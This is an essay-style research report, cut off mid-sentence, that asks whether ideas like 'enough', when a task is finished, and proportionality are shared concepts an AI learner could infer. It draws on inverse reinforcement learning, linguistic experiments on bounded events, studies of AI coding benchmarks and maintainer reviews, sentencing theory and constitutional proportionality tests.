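An observer could also examine the person's reasoning. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, from her cards, that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confidence, that his hand is better. Someone who could read her reasoning would know which she wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann add that this works only if the observer knows what the parts of her reasoning stand for, which is a hard problem in itself.

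Sometimes a person may have no stable amount that counts as enough. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. If people's sense of what something is worth to them can shift that easily, their sense of what is enough probably can too. A learner might then do better to predict a range than to keep looking for a single true number.

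### Rules that fit every example

Philosophers know a more general version of this problem. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to count up in twos. The pupil does it correctly as far as 1,000, then writes 1,004 and 1,008 and insists that he is going on in the same way. In his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. He defines "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise, so everything the person has done so far fits quus as well as it fits plus.

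Kripke's sceptic goes further than the engineers and argues that no fact about the person's past or mind settles which rule they meant. In the solution Kripke finds in Wittgenstein, the community counts someone as adding if their answers agree with everyone else's. If following a rule were only a matter of such agreement, all limits and all of arithmetic would be conventions.

Defenders of natural abstractions can reply more simply that real learners hardly ever consider quus, because they share the strong bias that lets babies pick up words so quickly. Quus needs an extra number that nothing in the world determines. If a learner halves its initial confidence in a rule for every extra bit needed to state it, then choosing a break point from a thousand candidates takes about 10 bits and makes each such rule about a thousand times less credible than plain addition. Wittgenstein's pupil is rare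 for the same reason. This reply addresses why people agree on an answer, which is what the natural abstraction hypothesis is about, but it doesn't refute Kripke's sceptic, who also wants to know what makes the answer correct.

A bias toward simple rules plausibly helps a learner infer the general form of "enough". After watching a few gardeners, the learner will expect them to stop when more isn't worth the trouble, and won't expect that rule to expire next March. The bias is less helpful for inferring the exact limit. A rule with a limit of 15 litres takes as long to state as one with a limit of 16, so simplicity doesn't favour either.

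The bias can still help where something happens at a particular amount. If water starts to run off the bed at 15 litres, a learner will reasonably suspect that the gardener stops because of the run-off. But the gardener could also be stopping because the can holds 15 litres or because a neighbour complains at that point, and these break points are just as noticeable. A shared bias towards natural break points would lead different learners to the same short list of explanations, but it would not show which one was true of this gardener.

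### What else a learner could observe

Everyday life changes the drawbacks of continuing a task, which gives a learner some of the variation it needs. The gardener may have a sore back one week, and a neighbour may be on holiday the next. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that observing one person adapt to a changing environment can be as informative as observing several people in different environments. An observer who can arrange the changes, like the experimenter with a mouse and a maze in Amin and Singh's *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), doesn't have to wait for them to happen.

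With enough variety, this works on a very large scale. Rawat and Rust describe a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance and hills, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Those trips covered a huge range of conditions, while a learner watching a hundred similar evenings in one garden would see far less variety.

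A learner learns as much from the explanation "I stop when the can's empty" as from several weeks of observation. People are probably more reliable when they describe a rule like this than when they say how much they value a crisp lettuce, because even the order of questions can change how people assess their own values, as Armstrong and Mindermann note.

Corrections show how much error someone will tolerate, which a record of their usual choice may not. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that for one broad class of people who are still learning what to do, an observer can recover only which action they prefer in each situation, not how much worse the others are. Suppose the gardener would like 30 litres from the hose, values water as in the table, and would intervene only if a helper's mistake cost more than 20 pence. The gardener will then say nothing as long as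 the helper pours between about 24 and 36 litres. This silence tells the helper that any error hardly matters to the gardener, but not that it has poured exactly 30 litres.

Regret is the most direct evidence for telling wants from mistakes. A gardener who pours 30 litres from the new hose, finds the bed waterlogged and wishes they had stopped sooner was probably careless. Another stops at 15, finds the lettuces drooping and wishes they had a bigger can, so they never thought 15 was enough. A third sees the same droop but says the walk to the tap wasn't worth it. They have no regret and would stop at 15 again. A gardener may also regret a sensible amount after an unexpected heatwave, so regret that recurs in ordinary weather is better evidence. Regret is still behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to it too, and the learner has to assume that people mostly regret what they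 would rather not have done.

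## Is the end of a task a boundary that everyone sees?

A learner that sees a gardener put down the hose has to work out whether the job is over or the gardener is only resting. This is easy for some activities, such as building a wall, where someone who stops at knee height clearly hasn't finished. A stroll has no such point of completion, and the walker can turn back anywhere.

Linguists call an activity bounded if it has a built-in end and unbounded if it doesn't. In English, the choice between "in" and "for" shows the difference. People build a wall in a week but stroll for an hour, and swapping the two words sounds odd. Another difference is that almost any ten minutes of a stroll is itself a stroll, while no part of building a wall amounts to building that wall.

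A built-in end is different from a goal. In examples from Ji and Papafragou's *Is there an end in sight?* (2020), a lake freezes over without anyone intending it, and a girl plays the piano to relax, though no particular note completes her playing. If she is playing the Moonlight Sonata, she can be described as playing the piano or as playing the sonata, but only the second description has a built-in end.

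"Water the garden" passes both tests, since a helper can water the garden in an hour or for an hour. The phrase doesn't specify whether the owner wants the soil to be wet enough or wants the helper to spend some time watering.

### Do people notice ends?

Ji and Papafragou filmed an actor doing everyday things in matched pairs. She dressed a teddy bear in one film and patted it in the other, or ate a pretzel and then ate Cheerios from a large bag. Forty American students watched eight pairs, with a red frame around one film in each, and tried to work out which kind of film had the frame. For half of them it marked the events with ends, and for the other half the events without. They then judged new films, where guessing would have given 50%. Three more experiments, each with forty new students, changed the conditions:

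| Conditions | Correct when the frame marked events with an end | Correct when it marked events without one |
|---|---|---|
| Films in matched pairs | 92.5% | 76.3% |
| Single films, no pairs | 80.6% | 53.8% |
| Half the test films stopped after the first quarter | 85.0% | 73.8% |
| Students counted in twos while learning | 82.5% | 68.1% |

The shortened films matter most for the concept of "finished". Students did about as well with films that showed only the first bite of a food as with complete films, so they hadn't just learned to spot whether the actor got to the end. The counting task made it hard for students to describe the films to themselves, which suggests they weren't just sorting English sentences.

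They may have learned something slightly different, though. When Ji and Papafragou asked what the red frame meant, most students talked about events being organised or neat, and only two of the forty in the experiment with shortened films mentioned completion. Some of the pairs do differ in tidiness, as sorting pawns by colour is neater than mixing them. Ji and Papafragou interpret the answers as attempts to describe the internal structure of events, which seems right for the pretzel but less certain for the pawns.

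In 2015, Brent Strickland and colleagues showed verbs from Italian, Dutch and Turkish sign languages to English speakers who knew no sign language, and asked them to choose between possible meanings. People tended to choose meanings with an end, such as "decide", for signs that came to a sharp visual stop, and meanings without an end, such as "think", for signs that didn't. They were usually right, because sign languages tend to mark the difference in the same way. Invented signs with a sharp stop had the same effect, so people weren't relying on signs that mimed their meanings.

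All these experiments tested speakers of English, which marks the distinction clearly. *Shared Principles of Individuation Underpin Object–Event Correspondences Cross‐Linguistically* (Lee and Papafragou, 2026) therefore compared 47 English speakers with 46 Mandarin speakers, using many of the same films. Each film was divided into four parts, the middle two were swapped, and participants were asked whether the new version was identical to the original. Both groups noticed the swap more often when the event had an end, and the size of this effect did not differ detectably between them.

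With short clips instead of whole films, the effect was larger in English speakers than in Mandarin speakers. The difference disappeared when everyone had to repeat a four-digit number aloud, so the English speakers had probably been describing the clips to themselves. The Mandarin speakers knew some English, and many lived abroad, but neither affected their results.

The swap result may simply reflect how alike two stretches of someone waving a handkerchief look. Even a computer program with no concept of an event would tend to miss the change. This possibility makes the experiment weaker evidence about human concepts, but it supports the case that the distinction is natural, because the films themselves would then differ in a way that any learner could pick up.

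Lee and Papafragou would dispute that conclusion. They hold that the distinction isn't found in the physical world, since the same movement can be described as running or as running to the store. They are right that the movement alone doesn't determine the description, but an observer who knows that someone is running to the store can predict where they will stop. Ji and Papafragou point out that someone who knows the piece will be the Moonlight Sonata can expect about 15 minutes of music, while "playing the piano" implies no particular length. Endpoints are useful to anything that has to predict what happens next, whether or not it shares the person's goals.

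Viewers also seem to track the ends of events without being asked. In *Boundedness in Event Cognition*, people responded to interruptions during films, and the difference between their responses at the midpoint and near the end depended on whether the event was bounded.

### Saying it was done when it wasn't

An English speaker who says "I fixed the car" can't add "but I didn't finish fixing it". In many other languages, the nearest equivalent allows this. A Mandarin speaker can use the plain verb *xiū*, to repair, for work on a tap that still drips. To say that the repair succeeded, the speaker adds a second element, as in *xiū-hǎo*, roughly "repair-good". In a Hindi example that the linguist Mona Singh published in 1998, someone eats a cake today and will eat the rest tomorrow. *How to End Without Ever Finishing*, a 2000 paper by Jean-Pierre Koenig and Nuttanart Muansuwan, describes a similar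 pattern in Thai. Lee and Papafragou cite related findings for Russian, Finnish and Hungarian.

Although these sentences are good evidence that grammar varies, they are only weak evidence that the concept of completion varies too. A speaker who talks about eating the rest of a cake tomorrow must have some idea of what eating all of it would be. The languages differ in how much a speaker asserts by default, but all of them let people say that something is completely done.

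When describing the films, English speakers used phrases with a built-in end for 91% of the bounded events, while Mandarin speakers used phrases without one for 54% of them. Yet in the later experiments, Mandarin speakers were about as good as English speakers at noticing when someone had rearranged such an event. The grammatical difference could still mislead a helper. A helper who is told in Mandarin only that someone "repaired" a tap knows that work took place, but not whether the tap still drips.

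In 1999, the linguists Jennifer Hay, Christopher Kennedy and Beth Levin discussed English verbs of gradual change, including "lengthen". When a tailor lengthens a pair of trousers, the job has an end because people share an idea of how long trousers should be, but no particular length completes the change when traffic lengthens a commute. The verb is the same, so the end of the tailor's job must come from what people expect of trousers. To recognize that end, a learner would need to know about fashion and the customer's legs as well as cloth.

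### Dividing a film into events

Swallow and Wang (2020), in *Culture influences how people divide continuous sensory experience into events*, found some variation in perception itself. They showed 152 Indian and American viewers films from both countries of everyday activities, such as making coffee, and asked them to identify the events. The Americans identified more events. Their boundaries were more closely tied to visual changes, while the Indian viewers' were more closely tied to changes in the actor's goal. Swallow and Wang found no evidence that familiarity with an activity made a difference.

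Two people can divide a film of someone making coffee into different events and still agree about when the coffee is ready. One may count filling the kettle as a separate event, while the other treats it as part of making coffee. So the result doesn't show that the two groups would disagree about whether a task was finished, but it does suggest that they might look for different signs that it was. If the gardener coils up the hose while the far end of the bed is still dry, an observer who relies on visible changes may think the job is over, while one who follows the goal may expect the gardener to come back.

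People may also believe they saw an ending that they only inferred. In *How does it end?*, a study of how viewers fill gaps in filmed activities, viewers inferred more of what was missing from summaries made from the final parts of events. This is a sensible way to watch a film, but it could lead people to think work is finished when someone has tidied it away before completing it.

The researchers deliberately chose clear examples, so none of these studies tests serious disagreement about whether an end has arrived. In a check on a larger set of the films, viewers said that 87% of the bounded events had a beginning, a midpoint and a specific endpoint, compared with 21.5% of the unbounded ones. Everyone can see when a pretzel is gone, but it is much harder to tell when a repair, an essay or a computer program is finished, even though people agree that each can be.

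### When is a software fix finished?

Open-source software provides unusually good evidence about this because projects keep records of which proposed changes were accepted. Someone submits a change, called a pull request, and a maintainer responsible for the project decides whether to merge it into the main code.

Suppose a user reports that a website's sign-up form rejects the surname O'Brien, and an AI agent changes the form to accept apostrophes. The user may consider the job done once Ms O'Brien can sign up. An automated test might also check that the form still rejects a blank name. The maintainer may want the agent to use the project's existing name-checking code, and may expect it to notice the same fault on the account page. The task has an end by each of these standards, but the end comes at a different point.

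SWE-bench Verified, for several years a standard test of AI programming, contains 500 real problems from open-source projects. A solution counts as correct if it passes automatic tests that the AI never sees, which come from the change that humans made to fix the problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that one of the company's models had failed to solve consistently. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these problems.

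In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, but that name wasn't in the problem description, so an AI could solve the problem and still fail by calling its function something else. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that wasn't in the description. For example, the original programmers had fixed three faults in a mathematical function at once, but the AI received a description of only one. Models often fixed that fault and then failed because of the other two.

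OpenAI audited only problems that were hard for its model, so the rate of faulty problems in the full set is lower. The faulty problems it found make up about 16% of all 500, and there may be others it didn't audit. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were invalid, and noted that a looser criterion would bring the figure closer to 5%. The number of bad tests therefore depends partly on what the person counting expects a programmer to work out.

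### Would a maintainer accept it?

Work can also pass the tests and still not be ready to use. In 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an AI agent's work on 18 programming tasks. The agent passed the tests on about 38% of them, but the reviewers judged none of its solutions fit to merge without changes. They found gaps in the agent's own tests and documentation, and code that was hard to read or badly formatted.

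METR's staff had made those judgments themselves, but for *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) they recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told who or what had written them. They would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for how strict they were with human work. Some rejected changes broke other code or didn't properly solve the problem. Others worked but were too verbose or ignored the project's standards.

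METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work. The agents had one attempt each, while a human programmer can usually respond to a reviewer's comments and try again. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which suggests that a learner can get better at meeting a maintainer's standard, not just at passing tests.

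METR found a test too lenient that OpenAI found too strict, which may be because they reviewed different samples and applied different standards. METR did check whether the test was too strict. Maintainers reviewed a small sample of changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid solution for only one problem. But OpenAI examined problems that a model kept failing, where unfair tests should be more common. OpenAI also asked whether a solution did what the description required, while METR's maintainers asked whether they would merge it. A change that solves the problem in clumsy code could therefore be an unfair failure by OpenAI's standard and a fair one by METR's.

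The programming company Cognition has tried to build the maintainer's standard into the test. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe how maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, writing criteria for what they would accept. Some criteria are blockers, and a change that fails any of these scores zero. Others, such as readability, affect the score but wouldn't necessarily prevent a merge. The criteria also check that a change leaves unrelated code alone.

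One task was to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the rest with an older method. The user would see exactly the same message, but the maintainer's criteria blocked the change because if someone later altered where the new function sent its output, only the first line would go to the new place.

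That standard is stricter than the user's but not arbitrary. A learner that knew people would keep changing the program for years could work out why the mixed method was risky. It would have more trouble inferring that this maintainer considered the risk serious enough to refuse the change, when another might have merged it and left a comment.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) requires more thoroughness. If the request mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a closely related place, the agent is supposed to infer from the request and the existing code that it should fix both. OpenAI's audit treated tests for unstated behaviour as faults, while Cognition includes some on purpose. The two can be consistent, because OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later audit of another benchmark, counts as faults only requirements that nobody could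 reasonably infer. But people then have to agree on what is reasonable to infer, and Ms O'Brien and the maintainer may not.

When Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%. The share of its changes that a maintainer would accept should be at least that high, because a change that clears every blocker can still lose marks for style.

Stronger models' scores fell less on the new version. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped about 9 points from its 54.6% on the previous version, while Kimi K3, a weaker model, fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. We would expect this if stronger models are better at inferring what maintainers leave unsaid. But the new tasks are also larger, so the weaker models may have found the programming too hard.

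### How far do maintainers agree with one another?

A standard that only one person holds would be hard for a learner to discover in advance. METR's study gives some idea of how much maintainers share a standard. Alongside the AI's work, the maintainers reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and they accepted about 32 of them (68%). The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 80%.

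This only roughly measures how often two maintainers agree. The projects had merged the changes years earlier, and their standards may have risen since. The reviewers also lacked some of the automatic checks they would normally use. The sample contained no human changes that the projects had rejected, so we don't know how often today's maintainers would have accepted those. A better study would give the same new changes to several maintainers of one project and compare their decisions.

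The maintainers' judgments were much closer to the original decisions when METR asked how far along the work was. On average, they considered the human changes 90% of the way to being mergeable, and they rated about 85% of the changes at least four-fifths of the way there. So at least one in six of the human changes didn't pass even though the project had once accepted it and the reviewer considered it nearly finished.

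Cognition's work suggests that a task isn't always finished when the change is merged, either. For 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, the model solution differs from the change that the project merged. Some differences may only reflect how Cognition framed the task. Others corrected faults that the original programmers had missed, including a security weakness that an AI agent found and Cognition reported to the maintainers.

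Reviewers similarly disagree about whether a test is fair. In its later audit, OpenAI had five engineers review each of 286 suspicious tasks, while AI agents and a researcher reviewed the same tasks separately. The engineers classed 249 tasks as broken, and the AI-assisted review classed 200 as broken. Where the AI-assisted review had named a type of fault, the engineers' judgments overlapped with it in 74% of cases. The engineers decided that the main problem was a test that let incomplete work through in 9.4% of the whole benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the AI-assisted review.

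The idea that some activities have ends looks like a good candidate for a natural abstraction, because it helps a learner predict what will happen and speakers of two very different languages pick it up from the same films. People can also broadly recognise when work is close to done. Whether a particular piece of work is finished is much less settled, because that depends on who will use it, who will look after it and how much trouble they will tolerate later. A learner can discover much of this from a project's history, but the history also records people changing their minds.

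Some requests have no built-in end. If someone asks a programmer to "make the website faster", the programmer can nearly always save another fraction of a second. People may not notice when they have made such a request. In Ji and Papafragou's experiments, students who saw single films without matched pairs could learn to pick out events with ends, but did no better than chance at picking out events without them. An agent asked to make the website faster has to ask how fast it needs to be, and for whom, because the work has no natural point of completion.

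## Do people everywhere agree on what is proportionate?

A programmer who could keep making a website faster forever will usually stop when the next improvement isn't worth the effort. To judge proportion like this, people compare what is at stake with what someone does about it. They compare the gravity of an offence with the severity of the sentence in punishment, work with reward in sharing earnings, and the importance of an aim with the burden of pursuing it in government.

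The simplest rule for matching two scales is

response = k × stake

where k is the same in every case. Under this rule the response grows with the stake, which gives an ordering, and k determines how large the response is, which gives a setting. Sometimes the situation fixes k. If two people earn £12 together and one of them did three quarters of the work, proportionate shares are £9 and £3. But no country has a fixed stock of prison years to divide among its criminals, so someone has to decide how many a robbery is worth.

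### Ranking crimes and fixing the scale

In *Proportionality, Censure, and the Principles of Sentencing*, the legal theorist Andrew von Hirsch builds a theory of punishment around the difference between ordinal and cardinal proportionality. Ordinal proportionality requires courts to punish equally serious crimes equally and more serious crimes more severely. Cardinal proportionality concerns how severe the whole scale of punishments should be. Most people would agree that armed robbers deserve a substantial punishment, but a judge can't work out from that whether to impose two years or three.

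Von Hirsch explains this by arguing that punishment expresses blame, and that how much hardship it takes to express a given amount of blame is partly a convention. A fine and a tax can take the same sum from someone, but only the fine expresses disapproval. If a country halved all its sentences, two years might eventually express as much blame as four years did before. In this report's terms, then, ordinal proportionality is an ordering and cardinal proportionality is a setting.

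Each country sets its own scale of punishments, but there seem to be broad limits on how lenient or severe that scale can be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to the Notion of Retributive Proportionality* imagines one country where every punishment is a fine of $1 to $100 and another where every punishment is 40 to 60 years in prison. Both could rank crimes perfectly, yet the first would fine a murderer $100 and the second would lock up a litterer for 40 years.

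The spacing between punishments also matters. The philosopher Douglas Husak treats this as a separate question, asking whether the severity of punishment should rise in a straight line with the seriousness of the crime or follow some other curve. Suppose two countries rank ten crimes identically and give the worst one 20 years. If the first country takes off two years at each step down, the fifth-worst crime gets 12 years. If the second halves the sentence at each step, the same crime gets 15 months.

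### How well do people's rankings agree?

People agree remarkably well when researchers ask them to rank clear cases. Jones, Robinson and Kurzban (2007), in *The Origins of Shared Intuitions of Justice*, describe an experiment in which people ranked 24 short accounts of crimes by how much punishment each deserved. The usual measure of agreement for such a task is Kendall's W:

W = 12S / (m² × (n³ − n))

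Here m people rank n cases, and S measures how far the cases' total ranks are spread out. W ranges from 0, when the rankings have nothing in common and the totals are all alike, to 1, when everyone gives the same ranking and the totals differ as much as possible. In the experiment W was 0.95, about what researchers find when people compare the brightness of patches of dots. It was 0.52 for readers of a travel magazine who ranked eight destinations, and 0.095 for economists who ranked their field's top twenty journals.

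Braman, Kahan and Hoffman (2010) object in *A Core of Agreement* that the experimenters built their 24 cases only from features they already expected nearly everyone to agree on. Robinson and colleagues confirm this. To represent fraud, for example, they used a shop clerk who shortchanges a customer, because nearly everyone expects correct change.

The choice of cases can greatly change how much people appear to agree. Suppose each person's rating combines a shared judgement with a personal deviation. For two people's ratings to correlate at 0.95, the shared differences between cases must be about 4.4 times as large as the personal deviations. If the same people judged cases that were only a quarter as far apart, the correlation would fall to about 0.54.

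Braman and colleagues also point out that people who agree that murder is worse than theft can disagree about what counts as murder. Americans are deeply divided over a battered woman who kills her husband in his sleep, and over a man who kills an attacker when he could easily have run away. The chapter *Disagreements about Justice* (2013) reports that agreement breaks down as cases move away from the core of violence, theft and fraud. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people rank plain wrongs in the same order, but little evidence about the cases that end up in political arguments.

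### Ancient laws and the price of a thumb

Modern people might agree because they have all grown up with similar laws and films. Daniel Sznycer and Carlton Patrick tried to rule this out in a 2020 study by using laws that their participants had never seen. They explain in *Hammurabi in the genome* that they chose the Laws of Eshnunna, a Mesopotamian code about 3,800 years old, and the Tang Code, from China about 1,400 years ago, because both list enough offences with punishments on a common scale. According to UCF's *New study offers clues to origin of laws*, the participants came from the United States and India, and each rated offences from one of these codes or from Pennsylvania's modern criminal code.

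Participants read the offences but not the punishments. Some set fines and others set prison terms. The more serious they considered an offence, the more severely the ancient law tended to punish it. Sznycer and Patrick call the match substantial but imperfect in The Conversation's *Intuitions about justice are a consistent part of human nature*. One important mismatch concerns the killing of an innocent slave by a master. Participants thought this was very serious, but under the Tang Code the master faced a year of penal servitude, which he could avoid by paying 20 measures of copper. Someone who beat a person to death in a brawl faced strangulation or a payment of 120 measures.

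A Tang official and a modern American could know the same facts about that death and still rank it differently, because they disagree about how much a slave's life matters. Sznycer and Patrick conclude that the human sense of justice combines universal principles with details that each society fills in. That seems reasonable, but here the local details changed the ranking as well as the severity.

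For *Laws about bodily damage originate from shared intuitions*, Wee, Sznycer and Krems (2025) asked 614 people in the United States and India about losing more than thirty body parts and abilities, from a canine tooth to the hearing in one ear. Different groups rated how difficult life would be after the loss, how angry the person would be, or how much compensation a worker should get. Wee and colleagues then compared the answers with compensation laws from Indiana, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and with medieval codes from Kent (about 600) and the Swedish island of Gotland (about 1220).

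Average ratings in the United States and India correlated at 0.86, and payments under the five codes correlated with one another at 0.87. The Indiana payments correlated at 0.90 with how difficult both Americans and Indians thought life would be without the body part. Agreement on the five fingers was less certain, partly because five items are too few for a precise estimate. The Kentish king Æthelberht set 11 shillings for a little finger and 4 for a middle finger, whereas the little finger has the lowest payment of the five in Indiana's schedule.

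These correlations can't reveal whether people agree about the amount of compensation. For any positive b,

correlation(a + bX, Y) = correlation(X, Y)

so if Indiana multiplied every payment by ten, all its correlations would stay the same. Wee and colleagues accordingly claim only that people agree on the order.

People are especially likely to agree on the relative value of body parts, because human bodies work in much the same way everywhere. Someone who knew what people do with their hands could work out that losing a thumb is worse than losing a toenail, but would have no comparable way to conclude that a slave's life is worth less than a free man's.

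### The same burglar in different countries

People agree much less about how severe a punishment should be than about which crimes are more blameworthy. In *Judgments about Justice as a Human Universal*, Robinson says that people who agree on relative blame need not agree on the specific sentence. Some people favor harsher punishments than others do for all crimes.

Countries differ too. The International Crime Victims Survey asked people in many countries how a court should sentence a 21-year-old man convicted of burglary for the second time, this time for stealing a colour television. In the 2000 survey, more than half of the Americans chose prison, compared with about one in eight of the French. Maximum penalties also vary. Norway's ordinary maximum sentence is 21 years, although its courts can detain dangerous offenders for longer. Some American states still execute murderers.

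Part of the gap may come from what people expect prison to be like or to achieve. In the 1970s, the criminologist Graeme Newman found that people in six countries ranked wrongful acts in broadly similar ways. According to Jones and colleagues, he also noted that people who agree an act is serious may disagree about whether the state or the family should deal with it. A learner that ranked every burglary correctly would still need to know which country it was in to predict the sentence.

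### Sharing sweets after unequal work

Experiments on merit can test the form of the rule more directly, because the total reward is fixed. In Western countries, children seem to connect work with reward early. In 2012, Nicolas Baumard and colleagues found that three-year-olds who had to divide a reward unequally preferred to give more to the harder worker.

Infants may have a similar expectation. Stephanie Sloane, Renée Baillargeon and David Premack reported in the same year that 21-month-olds looked longer, a sign of surprise according to researchers, when an experimenter rewarded two people although only one of them had tidied away the toys. A related finding has since failed to replicate. In a 2024 study, 37 laboratories found that babies under eleven months showed no preference for a character that helped another over one that got in its way. That study tested helping, not merit, so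 it doesn't refute the result about rewards, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on a single infant experiment.

*Fair Is Not Fair Everywhere* (Schäfer et al., 2015) tested whether children in other societies follow the same rule. The study included 155 children aged 4 to 11: 56 from a German suburb, 45 Hai‖om from Namibia, and 54 Samburu from Kenya. The Hai‖om have traditionally gathered wild food and share it roughly equally. The Samburu herd livestock, and their elders hold most of the wealth and authority.

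The children fished for magnetic cubes in pairs. Unknown to them, the experimenters had made some cubes less magnetic, so that either each child caught six, or one caught nine and the other three. The pair then received twelve sweets in a tube, one for each cube, and the experimenter left the room while the children divided the sweets. In another condition, the experimenter did the fishing and assigned nine cubes to one child and three to the other.

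| Result | German | Hai‖om | Samburu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal catches: pairs that split the sweets equally | 24 of 26 | 14 of 21 | 6 of 27 |
| Unequal catches: pairs in which the child with nine cubes got more than half | 63% | 68% | 46% |
| Unequal catches: median number of sweets for the child with nine cubes | 9 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Cubes assigned without work: pairs in which the child with nine got more than half | 32% | 38% | 31% |

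If each sweet had gone to one child or the other at random, the child with nine cubes would have got more than half about 39% of the time. The Samburu children's result was not detectably different from this chance rate. German children usually matched sweets to cubes exactly. Hai‖om children gave more to the child who had caught more, but not three times as much, so they seem to have agreed with the German children only about who should get more.

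The Samburu result is the more serious challenge to a universal concept, since the bigger catch made no clear difference to how the children divided the sweets. But it doesn't show what they thought was fair. In some Samburu pairs one child kept all twelve sweets, and the other may well have objected. Schäfer et al. suggest that the children had little experience of dividing things, because their elders usually do it. The study also didn't separate effort from skill, and a society might value one but not the other.

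Asking a child to divide a reward between two other people avoids some of these problems. Pierre Liénard and colleagues did this in 2013 with young children from the Turkana, herders who live near the Samburu, and reported that the children favoured the character who had contributed more. So children may link merit to reward in more places than the results with sweets suggest, even though they act on that link differently in different places. Schäfer et al. themselves find it hard to imagine a culture that would reward laziness over hard work.

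### A legal test that judges copied

Judges also use the word "proportionality" for a test of whether a government may restrict someone's rights. Von Hirsch distinguishes this test, which concerns what a measure might achieve, from proportionality in sentencing, which concerns a past crime. Stone Sweet and Mathews (2008) set out the test's usual steps in *Proportionality Balancing and Global Constitutionalism*. The judge asks whether the measure has a legitimate aim, whether it is suitable for pursuing that aim, and whether it is necessary, meaning that no less restrictive measure would work. If the measure passes, the judge weighs its benefits against the harm to the right.

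An 1886 case from Prussia illustrates necessity. The police had ordered a landowner to remove a post at the edge of his property because people might walk into it. The court ruled that he only had to light it after dark. If B is how far a measure achieves its aim and C is its cost to the person affected, the measure is unnecessary when some alternative satisfies

B(alternative) ≥ B(measure) and C(alternative) < C(measure)

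A judge can often settle this from the facts, without deciding how much safety matters compared with property. But the facts are not enough if the alternative is slightly less effective. Lamps go out, so a lit post is probably a little more dangerous than no post, and someone has to decide whether the extra risk is worth tolerating.

The final step always involves a decision of this kind. The judge has to ask whether

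w × B ≥ C

where w is the amount of lost freedom that a unit of public benefit can justify. Nothing in the four steps gives a value for w. Carl Gottlieb Svarez, who lectured on the subject to the Prussian crown prince in the 1790s, wanted the public benefit to be greater by a wide margin, which amounts to choosing a low w. A judge who cared more about public order could choose a higher one and apply the same test just as faithfully.

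Two German cases from 1929 show how much depends on the last step. Both concerned a law that let citizens detain fleeing suspects. In one, a hunter shot and wounded a fleeing trespasser. The court in Jena held that the shooting was lawful because he couldn't have stopped the man by milder means, and it expressly refused to weigh the interests involved. In the other, a motorist drove into the path of an oncoming car to stop a driver he wrongly suspected of misusing his headlights. The court in Hamburg asked whether the danger was proportionate to the interest in catching a wrongdoer, a test the hunter could easily have failed.

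When the garden tap fails, the helper can use the facts alone to rule out a water tanker if a watering can would save the lettuces, but not if only a tanker would.

Courts in many countries now use this test, but it spread from Germany, so its wide use is weaker evidence of convergence than it first seems. Stone Sweet and Mathews trace it from German writing on police powers in the late eighteenth century to Prussian administrative courts in the 1880s and West Germany's constitutional court in the 1950s. It then spread across Europe and to Canada, South Africa, Israel and the World Trade Organization. By the end of the 1990s, almost every effective system of constitutional justice had adopted its main features, with the partial exception of the United States.

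Most of this was copying. Courts in central and eastern Europe adopted the test soon after 1989 and cited German and European decisions as their authority. Canada's Supreme Court mentioned no foreign source when it set out the test in 1986, but its version was so close to the German one that Stone Sweet and Mathews presume the judges knew it, and the court acknowledged the influence in 2007. When dozens of courts learn the test from one another, their agreement is little more evidence of convergence than one court inventing it would be.

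American law is a better candidate for independent discovery. When American courts apply their strictest review, they also ask whether the government could have used a less restrictive means. They have not settled on how to do the final weighing, and *All Things in Proportion* (Mathews and Stone Sweet, 2011) describes deep conflict in the Supreme Court over whether, when and how to balance. This would make sense if the necessity test is easier to discover than a shared way of balancing, though one legal system is a very small sample.

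Even judges who copied the proportionality test had to find it worth copying. Stone Sweet and Mathews suggest that it appeals to judges because modern constitutions declare rights and then allow exceptions, and because a set procedure helps judges defend themselves against charges of bias. Other learners might never face these problems. The looser idea that punishments should fit crimes is much more widespread. Most stable legal systems include it, and it probably didn't spread from Prussia.

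### Common problems or common minds?

Perhaps people share an ordering because they all face the same problem in cooperating. Sznycer and Patrick argue that a victim who responds too weakly will be wronged again, while one who responds too strongly will provoke revenge. Any learner that lives among others, remembers injuries and can retaliate would face this problem, whether or not it could feel anger, and would have good reason to respond more strongly to greater harms. Wee and colleagues acknowledge that general learning could also explain their results, since people agree on the relative value of cars and cleaning tools too, which the brain can hardly have evolved to judge.

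Jones and colleagues prefer an evolutionary explanation. They argue that human groups live in such different conditions that social learning alone should produce more varied judgements than researchers find. This argument is weaker if people agree partly because researchers chose easy cases. In *Intuitions of Punishment* (2010), a reply to their critics, Owen Jones and Robert Kurzban also give culture a substantial role in forming people's judgements.

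There is better evidence for a specifically human contribution in how people ignore some of the incentives. To deter a rational thief, the expected penalty has to exceed the gain:

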